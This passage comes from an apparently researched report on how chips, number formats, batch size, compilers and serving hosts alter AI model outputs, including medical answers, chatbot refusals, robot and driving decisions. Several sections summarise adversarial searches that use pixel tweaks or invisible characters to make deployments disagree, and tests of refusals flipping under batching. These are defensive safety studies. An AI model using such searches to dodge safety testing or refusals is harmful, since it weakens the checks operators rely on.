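This is good evidence that quantization can affect safety, but little evidence about the effect of ordinary differences between chips. Rounding every weight and intermediate result to one of 16 values is a drastic change, and the model was small even for 2024. In the same study, a more careful method, which stored only the weights in 4 bits, lowered a larger robot-arm model's success rate from 74.0% to 70.8%. Park and colleagues also measured the driving model's speed and energy use on a CPU and a GPU, but did not compare how well it drove on each.

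### Medical answers on one GPU and on two

A hospital may test a medical model on one GPU and then use software that spreads it over several. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (copyright 2027, released September 2026) examined how this change affects the model's answers in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*. In the paper's opening example, a model labeled an image as an abdominal CT scan when running on one GPU and as a chest X-ray when running on two.

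The team first gave ordinary, unmodified questions to HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model. They compared a standard setup with DeepSpeed, a program that here divided the model between two GPUs:

| Set of questions | Questions | Outputs that differed |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, from the US | 14,369 | 24.85% |
| MedQA, from China | 34,253 | 25.80% |
| webMedQA | 16,407 | 45.82% |

These rates are high, but it is hard to tell how many patients such a change would affect. Wang and colleagues do not define a different output. If any change of wording counts, many of the differing answers could give the same advice. They also do not report how often one setup gave different outputs when run twice. Both setups used the same decoding settings, but if those settings sampled tokens at random, some outputs would have differed without any change of software. The rates also do not show which setup was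 right more often.

The study's other rates, from 0.21 to 0.98, measure how often a deliberate search found an input that made the two setups disagree. The team started with a medical image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels by at most 0.03 each, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The goal was to keep the answer correct on one GPU and make it wrong on several, within a set number of steps. A rate of 0.98 therefore means that the search succeeded for 98% of the starting images, not that the two setups disagree on 98% of ordinary scans.

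A similar search added invisible characters, which the model receives as extra tokens, to the end of written medical questions. The search found characters that made the two setups choose different answers for 43% to 53% of questions with one language model, and for 93% to 100% with the other three. The results matter most if someone might tamper with the inputs, or if a tester wants to find a model's weak points.

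Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy that uses higher precision only where it seems to be needed. They ran the same input through both setups and measured the average difference in each layer's output. For each layer, they then calculated the relative increase over the largest difference in earlier layers. An increase from 0.010 to 0.030, for example, gives (0.030 − 0.010)/0.010 = 2. They ran only the 5% of layers with the largest increases in a more precise format, such as single precision. Many of these layers handled positions or rescaled the numbers passing through the network.

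The table shows how often the image search succeeded on two GPUs before and after this change. The columns are four programs for running models on several GPUs, and a dash marks a combination the team could not run.

| Model | DeepSpeed | FSDP | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27% → 0% | 22% → 0% | – | – |
| RCLIP | 41% → 1% | 38% → 0% | – | – |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 51% → 19% | 47% → 30% | 98% → 45% | 96% → 7% |
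| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33% → 13% | 42% → 4% | 93% → 86% | 47% → 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33% → 24% | 65% → 38% | 81% → 17% | 81% → 1% |

The remedy reduced the search's average success rate from 0.56 to 0.21. It almost eliminated successful searches for the two simpler image models but barely helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B with vLLM or TensorRT-LLM, so an engineer would have to test it on the exact combination in use. The team did not apply it to the unmodified questions, so its effect on the 25% to 46% disagreement rates is unknown.

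### Refusals and the number of requests in a batch

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm. They often test this one prompt at a time, but a busy server processes many prompts together. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batch size alone can change whether a model refuses. In the first experiment, Kadadekar gave three small language models the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32, with greedy decoding. The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model and questions that test for bias. Ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning served as controls.

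Changing the batch size altered the automatic score for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of controls. Most of these changes were scoring errors, so the difference is weak evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. A reviewer read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. In many of the others, the model had just phrased its refusal differently. The correction lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, or roughly one in 600. This corrected rate depends on one person's judgment, and the paper doesn't give a separate one for the controls.

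A larger experiment with 15 models did not confirm that refusals are more fragile than other answers. Safety results changed 0.94 times as often as controls. The share of safety results that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict it. Models whose text changed more often also had more changed safety results (correlation 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, because a refusal cannot become an answer unless the text changes. The correlation is still useful, since an engineer can count changed texts without judging whether each one is harmful.

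In the larger experiment, 159 changes were from answering to refusing and 81 were from refusing to answering, so larger batches did not generally make these models less cautious. A separate experiment varied which other requests shared the batch. There, 28 of 31 changes went in the unsafe direction, but the overall effect was too small for the experiment to detect, since it could detect only effects of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Kadadekar confirmed in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together.

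The strongest evidence about the cause comes from replacing the kernels. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose results had changed before. The results changed again for 22 prompts with the server's standard kernels, but for none with kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, which also left every text unchanged. This agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's experiment and shows that differences in the order of addition can affect whether a model refuses, at least for three small models on one type of GPU.

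Kadadekar also writes that quantization affects safety results much more than batch size does, and recommends testing quantization first. The paper bases this claim on companion studies but does not give their figures, so readers cannot tell how much larger the effect is. The claim is plausible, though, and fits Cankaya's comparison of quantization with a change of GPU.

### From a flip to an accident

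Suppose a car's computer makes ten decisions per second, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of differing from the decision that the machine used for the safety tests would have made. The computer makes a million decisions in about 28 hours of driving, so it would average one differing decision in that time. A one-hour trip would have a 3.5% chance of containing at least one. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving eight hours a day, would average about 288 differing decisions a day.

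The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and a rate that low is hard to demonstrate. If a test finds no flips in n independent decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Rane's strict single-precision conversions changed no decisions on 7,854 images, but the true rate for any one conversion could still be as high as one flip in about 2,600. An engineer would need three million independent decisions without a flip to support a rate of one in a million. At ten decisions per second, that would take 83 hours of driving, and longer in practice because consecutive camera images are nearly identical and don't count as independent tests.

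Most flips would not cause an accident. For a flip to cause one, the two actions must lead to noticeably different outcomes, which is rarely true on an empty road. The new action must also be worse than the original, and sometimes it is better. The change must last long enough to matter. The next decision comes a tenth of a second later, when a car moving at 20 meters per second has traveled only two meters, and a well-designed controller usually steers back. Finally, every other safeguard, such as an automatic emergency brake or an attentive driver, must fail.

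The accident rate is the flip rate multiplied by the probability of each of these conditions, given that the earlier ones hold. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

| Condition | Probability | Average driving time between events |
|---|---|---|
| A flip occurs | One in a million per decision | 28 hours |
| The choice of action matters | 1% | 2,800 hours |
| The new action is the worse one | 50% | 5,600 hours |
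| Later decisions do not correct it | 10% | 56,000 hours |
| No other safeguard prevents the accident | 10% | 560,000 hours |

One car would have to drive nonstop for about 63 years to reach 560,000 hours, but the fleet of 1,000 cars would do so in about 69 days. Some flips would cause accidents that the test machine would have avoided, but the total number of accidents need not rise, because other flips would prevent accidents that the test machine would have had. The developer would still have lost some of the assurance the safety tests were meant to provide.

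The result depends heavily on what share of flips happen when the choice matters. Flips happen only when the margin is small, and a model may well be least certain in unusual and dangerous situations. If 20% of flips happened when the choice mattered, instead of 1%, the fleet would have one of these accidents every three or four days. None of the driving or robot studies measured this share.

Flips may also cluster in time and across cars. Cars with the same chip and software will often make the same rounding errors, so a scene that causes a flip in one car could cause the same flip in many others. Someone who searches for near-ties, as Wang and colleagues did with medical images, could make flips far more common than in ordinary use.

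Some decisions cannot be corrected even a tenth of a second later. A gripper that opens at the wrong moment may already have dropped its load, and a chatbot cannot take back dangerous instructions once someone has read them. If no correction were possible in the invented calculation, the 10% chance in the fourth row would rise to 100%, and accidents would be ten times as frequent.

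## What deployed systems have shown

Engineers who run a public service usually start with complaints and have to work back to a cause, unlike researchers in an experiment, who change one detail and look for an effect. Often several details of the service are changing at once. The engineers' accounts show which faults reach users, but rarely how many decisions each fault changed.

### Three faults in one chatbot service

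In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explained why its Claude models had been giving some users poor answers for several weeks. Anthropic said it runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Users began complaining in early August. Engineers could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, but an investigation that began in late August uncovered three overlapping faults.

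The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, the service sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error affected at most 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

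Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual errors were concentrated among fewer users because the service tended to keep a user on the same server, so one misrouted message often led to several more.

On August 25, a faulty setting on the TPU servers began to corrupt some output. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected two larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when engineers reversed the change.

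The remaining fault came from the TPU compiler and affected how the software chose the next token. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the candidates during greedy decoding. The models calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler had converted some steps to 32 bits for speed, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In a hypothetical example, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.501, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses the bfloat16 value, which is rounded to 0.5, it discards the most probable token.

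The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and could miss the most probable token however much more probable it was than the others.

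Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and suspects that it affected Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. The bug was hard to trace because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs, which is good evidence that the fault lay in the TPU version and not in the method. Anthropic switched to an exact method and now runs some of these steps in 32 bits.

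Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group. These checks missed all three faults. The company says this happened because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

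Such a fault can easily go unnoticed in a test score. If 0.8% of requests went wrong and every one of them produced a wrong answer, accuracy would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a score of 80% on 1,000 questions. A test on a correctly configured server would not detect a routing error at all, however many questions it contained.

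This account comes from Anthropic itself, which denies that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand and attributes the complaints to the three faults alone. The account gives the share of requests affected only for the routing error, and it does not report how far accuracy fell or whether refusals changed. The incident is therefore strong evidence that implementation faults reach users, but it provides little evidence about safety.

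### One model on many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model for paying customers. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a 30-problem mathematics competition. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores from 32 runs per host, and updated them five days later after some hosts had made repairs:

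| Host | August 15 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

An engineer at Microsoft traced Azure's low score to an old version of the serving program vLLM, which ignored the setting for how long the model should reason and ran every request at medium instead of high. Azure's score rose to match the leaders once Microsoft fixed this, which makes the explanation convincing. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its customers were getting deliberately altered weights. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's score.

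The research group Epoch AI later tested several open-weight models on GPQA's 198 science questions, using different hosts. One model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on some hosts and below 40% on others, according to figures published by The Decoder, a technology news site. Much of that gap had causes other than the model's reasoning. *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that Epoch AI counted a request as wrong if it still failed after retries. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Epoch AI also found that Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting when requests came through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. Changing how a model was divided among GPUs had only a small effect.

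Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, received similar complaints from users. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the odd scores to incorrect settings for choosing tokens. The company also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts that these settings did not explain. Outdated prompt templates can also make a model's calls to outside tools unreliable, so vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users of two Kimi K2 models to get versions with corrected templates.

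Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a more careful comparison in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference and reports each host's score as a percentage of the reference score. The tests cover difficult academic questions, long documents and tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software). For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference, because they read and formatted the commands differently. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored at most half the reference score on the academic questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large gaps are avoidable.

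The tool-call result is the most relevant to control because the host's software can change or prevent an action the model chose correctly if it parses the command incorrectly.

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts with overall scores from 78% to 104% of the reference, ten of them at 97% or above. A score above 100% does not necessarily mean that a host has improved the model, because the host and reference measurements both have some random error. The tests use the highest reasoning setting and the longest answers each host allows, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. The scores therefore combine the effects of hardware, software, number format and the host's own limits. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, which design their own chips, scored 92%, 90% and 99%, but the comparison cannot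 show whether the chips affected their scores.

A host may also run a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 services offering 13 open-weight models by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the answers can be used to identify them. The answers from 92 services matched the advertised model better than any of the 93 other models on file. Of these 92 services, 18 still differed measurably from other hosts of the same model, sometimes because of the reasoning setting. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reasoned on nearly every request at 11 hosts and on none at three.

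Of the four services that did not match, one behaved like the advertised model with reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained. The fourth advertised Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three tries, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly on three test messages. The host replied that it was running the official Llama model but did not address the token counts. Together, these findings are strong evidence of a substitution. On the day of the audit, four in ten requests for Maverick that did not specify a host were billed at that service's token counts, so a customer could have received answers from two different models without changing anything.

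None of these comparisons measured refusals or physical commands. Where investigators established a cause, it was usually a setting, length limit, template or command format, which fits Pape and colleagues' experiments on serving programs. Rounding differences between non-faulty chips probably explain little of the large gaps.

### When a chip is faulty

A chip can also be defective and return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Healthy chips of different models may round differently, but those of the same model give the same results when they run the same program. A defective chip gives different results from healthy chips of its own model, and its errors can be very large.

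Google and Meta both published reports in 2021 of hardware defects that silently corrupt data. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these and later studies found defects in individual devices that cause errors only under certain workloads or at certain temperatures. In *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021), Meta engineers describe writing a short program that reproduced one such error, adding it to their routine checks and finding more machines that failed it.

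More recent estimates are that silent faults affect about one device in a thousand. Meta (2025) gives this figure, compared with about one device in a million for stored bits flipped by events such as cosmic rays. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a similar estimate for Google's data centers, about 1,000 defective chips per million across 11 computing platforms, and treats it as a lower bound because tests miss some defects. Both figures are the share of devices affected, not the share of calculations that are wrong.

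Google finds suspect machines through customer complaints, screening tests and crash analysis. *ITHICA* (2026) reports that the company had taken more than 3,000 suspicious servers out of use, from a fleet with many millions of CPUs. Some of those servers may be healthy, so this number is not a defect rate.

Ma and colleagues cite two older figures for training. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Llama 3's largest version used about 16,000 GPUs, so Meta's figure is roughly one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The true rate of corruption could be much higher, because these were only the cases that engineers noticed. Neither company gives a rate per request for inference. Meta warns that one defective device can affect thousands of users and that corrupted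 results can bypass privacy or integrity rules, but it gives no example of such a bypass.

Ma and colleagues measured how real hardware defects affect training. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one running the same work. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so ordinary rounding differences could not explain any mismatch. Three of the defective machines made no errors in the initial test, while the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. On another, the wrong values were off by more than 100 times the correct value on average.

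The defects usually had only a mild effect on the finished models. Most defective machines, when used to train an existing language model further on question-answering tasks, produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers changed, but no more than they did with a new random seed. In one case, a sudden error near the end of training left a model with 0% accuracy on a task where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. An engineer would notice that failure at once, but would find it much harder to spot a model that kept its accuracy and changed some of its answers.

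A simple check for invalid numbers would miss most such errors. In simulated chip defects, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that only about 1% of 600 million corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", and the rest could be mistaken for ordinary results. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) likewise notes that a fault can look like harmless numerical noise, although some of the faults studied permanently changed the model's weights.

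If the one-in-a-thousand rate applied to chips in cars, a fleet of 1,000 cars with one AI chip each would contain one defective chip on average. But the rate comes from data centers, and chips for vehicles may face different tests and working conditions.

### What driving engineers report

Outsiders usually can't run a car maker's software, so Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. One, a senior engineer in the UK, said that models built in frameworks such as PyTorch may behave differently after engineers convert and optimize them and install them on a vehicle's more limited computer. Companies respond with dedicated integration work and then repeat simulation tests.

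The interviews confirm that people in the industry recognize the problem, but not how common or dangerous it is. The engineer spoke in general terms and gave no error rate or specific incident. Song and colleagues recruited seven of their nine interviewees through existing contacts, and they relied on the interviews without inspecting the companies' tests.

### Has such a detail caused physical harm?

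None of the company accounts, audits or experiments described so far links an injury, a crash or a recall to a chip model, number format, compiler or server load. The reversed gripper and the 4-bit driving model's collisions happened in simulators. But these sources are not accident investigations, so accident reports or recall notices could still contain such a case.

Such accidents may be very rare, but investigators could also miss one. To show that the equipment made the difference, they would have to replay the exact sensor data on the vehicle's own hardware and software, then on another machine, and find that the second machine produced a safer action. An engineer told Song and colleagues that complete vehicle logs can be hard to obtain. Another described critical failures that occur only occasionally and do not recur under the same conditions.

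Investigating a fault can change or hide it. Anthropic's compiler bug changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. One defective machine that Ma and colleagues tested made far fewer errors when they compared its work in more detail, probably because the extra checks reduced the load on the chip.

An investigator may also stop at an explanation that is true but incomplete. If a rounding difference kept a car from braking for a pedestrian in poor light, the log might show only that the model had scored "no obstacle" slightly higher. The investigator could reasonably blame the model or the light, and would have little reason to check whether the same model would have braked on the computer used in the developer's safety tests.

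## How engineers remove or bound the differences

Engineers who test a model on one computer and deploy it on another can try to make both computers give identical results. They can also show that the results differ by less than a set limit, or design the system so that a changed result does no harm.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

To stop the batch size from changing an answer, kernels must split their sums the same way for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales the numbers in each layer. Its matrix multiplication kernel used one configuration for every shape and was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. The slowdown was greatest for very small batches, which left much of the chip idle.

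Attention is harder because a long text requires long sums, even for a single request. The usual software splits each sum into as many equal parts as are needed to keep the chip busy. It might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and two parts of 500 when it is busy, which changes the rounding. The researchers fixed the size of the parts instead of their number, so a sum of 1,000 terms is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

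In a test of a whole server, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the new kernels, about 60% longer. The researchers attribute much of the slowdown to attention code that nobody had yet optimized. The kernels remove only the effect of batch size, so a different GPU or software version can still change the exact results.

The slowdown from fixing the order of addition may shrink. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler so that it always adds numbers in the same balanced tree, and rearranged the data to recover lost speed. On two recent NVIDIA chips, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed they reached when the compiler could choose any order. These results are for single kernels, so a whole server could slow down more or less.

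Cooper and colleagues describe another approach, LLM-42, in which the server generates text with fast ordinary kernels and periodically checks it against a replay in a fixed order. If the two differ, the server goes back and corrects the text. The server does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable answers.

### Why more digits are not enough

Single precision makes changed answers rare, but Yuan and colleagues found that it takes twice the time and memory of bfloat16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts each layer's weights to single precision just before using them. It uses 34% less memory than full single precision, but the model still produced different texts on different setups for up to about 3.4% of problems.

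Cooper and colleagues explain why some changes remain. They measured the margin between the top two tokens at 2.6 million positions in generated texts. For x below 0.1, the share of positions with a margin smaller than x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If moving to another chip shifts the margin by Δ, the token can flip only when the margin is smaller than Δ and the shift favors the runner-up. The shift favors the runner-up about half the time, so the chance of a flip is about ρΔ/2 per token.

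The table applies this formula with ρ = 0.1 and shifts close to the typical ones they measured:

| Method | Typical shift in the margin | Chance of a flip per token | Chance that a 1,000-token text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.06 | 0.3% | 95% |
| LayerCast | 0.00002 | One in a million | 0.1% |
| Identical arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra decimal digit of precision makes flips about ten times rarer but never eliminates them. At one flip per million tokens, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would have about 1,000 flips a day.

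### Matching results across chips

ReproFuse, the set of kernels Cooper and colleagues used to get identical bits on three chips, removes the shift in matrix multiplication. It reads the weights in bfloat16 and widens them to single precision inside the chip. The team tested three models on four sets of questions, using an A100, an L40S and an H100. Between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on different chips with ordinary bfloat16, compared with at most 0.51% with LayerCast.

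With ReproFuse, every text matched across all three chips in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem, but the final answer was the same on all three chips. The team traced the difference to the H100's attention code, which ReproFuse does not replace.

ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it moves half as much weight data from memory. But it cannot use the GPUs' matrix units, so most layers ran faster on the L40S than on the H100, which gets much of its usual advantage from those units.

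The team also found a difference that no kernel can fix, because it came from the prompt. One model's template inserts the current date, so its input changed when tests ran past midnight. In one comparison, the date change alone made the generated texts differ on up to 37.6% of problems.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, present RepOps, a library that fixes the order of arithmetic for all the operations in some common language models, including attention. In a matrix multiplication, different threads compute different entries of the result at the same time, but each entry's sum always runs from the first product to the last. The team measured how much longer Llama models took with RepOps than with standard software:

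| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-1B, inference | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-1B, inference | T4 | 218% |
| Llama-3.1-1B, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, inference | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |

Both versions ran in single precision, so an operator who now uses bfloat16 would probably see a larger slowdown than the table shows. RepOps supports only single precision and models that fit on one GPU, so it cannot run the largest language models.

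Fixed kernels can also make a training run repeatable, but they do not reduce the churn from a new seed or a new sample of data, because those change the calculation itself.

### How aviation compares the trained model with the installed one

Aircraft makers usually train a model on powerful computers and install it on a much smaller one. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American partner, is writing a standard for this process. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

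The draft divides the work into two stages. In the first, engineers design and train the model and check that it meets its requirements. Between the stages, they write a complete description of the model's operations and weights, leaving out anything that matters only for training. In the second stage, they replicate the model on the aircraft's computer and check the copy. A diagram of the process looks like a W because each stage goes down from requirements to details and back up through tests.

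The standard has missed its June 2026 publication target, which was given in SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The slides also mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. It was still unpublished in early December 2026, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a new target of December 31, 2026.

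The first edition will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stay fixed in use. It will also exclude aviation's two most critical safety levels, so engineers could not use it for a system whose failure could directly cause a crash. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use for robot control, in a later edition.

### Exact and approximate copies

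Aircraft engineers have long tested software on the computer that will run it in flight, unless they can justify relying on tests done elsewhere. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) discusses two possible justifications. One is that the model on the aircraft is an exact copy, which gives the same bits as the trained model on every input. The other is that it is an approximate copy, whose outputs may differ, but so little that it still meets every requirement the trained model met.

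To make an exact copy, engineers must specify the mathematics, the number formats, the order of every addition and multiplication, and the way the chip carries them out. For example, a compiler may keep an intermediate result in a register with extra digits, or write it to memory, which rounds it. The ONNX file format does not specify such details, and it does not fully define what happens when a result is too large for its number format.

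For an approximate copy, engineers set a tolerance ε, the largest allowed difference between the two versions' outputs. One of Valot and colleagues' examples is a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the designers allowed 0.07. If the installed version always stays within 0.017 of the trained one, its average error cannot exceed 0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07. The team did this calculation for eight measures of error and kept the smallest tolerance, 0.008. They then compared several versions with the trained model on 4,288 test inputs:

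| Version | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| Single precision, on a chip for embedded systems | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers, on a server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Half precision, on a server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, on a server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers, on a server | 0.02 | No |

The 0.008 tolerance is too generous, however. The formula behind it uses the model's average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel out. Suppose a model makes two errors, +1 and −1, and the installed version moves each result another 0.1 away from the truth. The average squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula gives a rise of only 0.01. Using the average size of the errors instead lowers the helicopter model's tolerance to about 0.003. The single-precision version still passes easily, but the half-precision version becomes borderline.

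A test on 4,288 inputs also cannot prove that the difference stays within the tolerance on every other input. Valot and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work could prove a limit or bound the probability of exceeding it. A practically sound verifier could prove such a limit for a small enough network.

### Checking a tolerance against a decision threshold

An installed copy of a trained model can stay within its tolerance and still make a different decision. Suppose a car brakes when a model estimates that an obstacle is less than 10 meters away, and engineers allow the installed copy's estimate to differ from the trained model's by up to 0.05 meters. If the trained model estimates 9.97 meters and the installed copy estimates 10.01, the difference of 0.04 meters is within the tolerance, but only the trained model would brake.

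If the trained model's estimate is below 9.95 or above 10.05 meters, the two versions make the same braking decision. Engineers can count the test scenes that fall between those values and examine each one. They can also make the installed car brake at 10.05 meters instead of 10. Whenever the trained model's estimate is below 10, the installed model's estimate is below 10.05, so the installed car brakes whenever the trained model would have. It will sometimes brake unnecessarily when the trained model's estimate is between 10 and 10.10 meters.

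Moving the threshold works for braking because braking slightly early is safer than braking late. It does not help when the choice is between steering left and steering right, because neither error is clearly safer.

For classifiers, Valot and colleagues calculate the lowest accuracy possible at each of several tolerances. This limits the loss of overall accuracy, but individual answers can still change. To ensure that no answer changes, engineers would have to check that each answer's margin exceeds 2ε.

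*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency requires applicants to document every conversion of a model between training and use, and to show that it does not degrade the model's behavior. If applicants later change the aircraft's computer, they must work out which checks to repeat, because the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

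### Designing for a changed answer

Engineers can also design a system not to act on close decisions. In the invented drone example, the drone would carry out the model's choice only when the margin is above the safe value of 0.04. Otherwise, it would hover and refer the decision to its operator.

This margin check is itself a threshold, so one drone can still act while the other hovers. Suppose the first machine gives option D a logit of 4.10 and option B 4.05. The margin is 0.05, so its drone carries out D. The second machine computes 4.09 and 4.07, a margin of 0.02, so its drone hovers. However, the check prevents one drone from carrying out D while the other carries out B.

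The fallback must therefore be safe, and what counts as safe depends on the situation. A drone with a low battery cannot hover for long, and a car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger. The check also relies on a correct value for ε, so it would not catch a compiler bug that shifts a logit by 5.

Engineers can remove some thresholds by blending the responses on either side, so that the output changes gradually. If a car's brakes come on gradually as the distance to an obstacle falls from 11 to 9 meters, estimates of 9.999999 and 10.000001 meters produce braking forces that differ by a millionth of full force. Blending is probably also why the robot model GR00T-N1.6 tolerated the change of number format that reversed SmolVLA's gripper. But blending doesn't work when the intermediate action is unsafe. For example, a car that averages "swerve left" and "swerve right" drives straight into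 the obstacle.

An independent monitor can catch errors of any size. For example, a simple program could use radar to apply the brakes whenever a collision is imminent, whatever the camera model outputs. The monitor should not share the model's chip or libraries, because one fault could then disable both. Bezzecchi and colleagues list monitors that run during operation among the methods European regulators are exploring for certification. A monitor can enforce only what its designers can express as a rule, so it is better suited to preventing collisions than to checking whether a chatbot's medical advice is sound.

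Finally, developers can repeat their safety tests on the hardware and software that will serve the public. They should compare individual decisions as well as total scores. Each setup needs its own test run, and the number of setups grows quickly. Three kinds of chip, six batch sizes and two software versions make 36 combinations, and every software update adds more. Even testing every combination will miss decisions that flip very rarely.

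### The dispute over identical bits

Requiring bit-identical results slows computation, but the more serious objection is that a wrong result can be repeated exactly. Yang and colleagues found an example in NVIDIA's matrix library. They multiplied matrices of ones, so each entry of the result should have equaled the number of products in its sum. For sums of 8,648 products, one version of the library returned 8,640 on a GB300 chip. It had divided the work among nine groups of threads and left out the last eight products.

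Repeating the calculation with the same version would give the same wrong total, so a repeatability test would pass. An older version gave the right total for 8,648 products but lost eight when there were 57,608, a case the newer version got right. Comparing the two versions would reveal both errors. If everyone used one bit-identical implementation, engineers could not find faults this way, and every machine would produce the same error. Ordinary PyTorch multiplication did not use the faulty code, so the bug may have affected few models.

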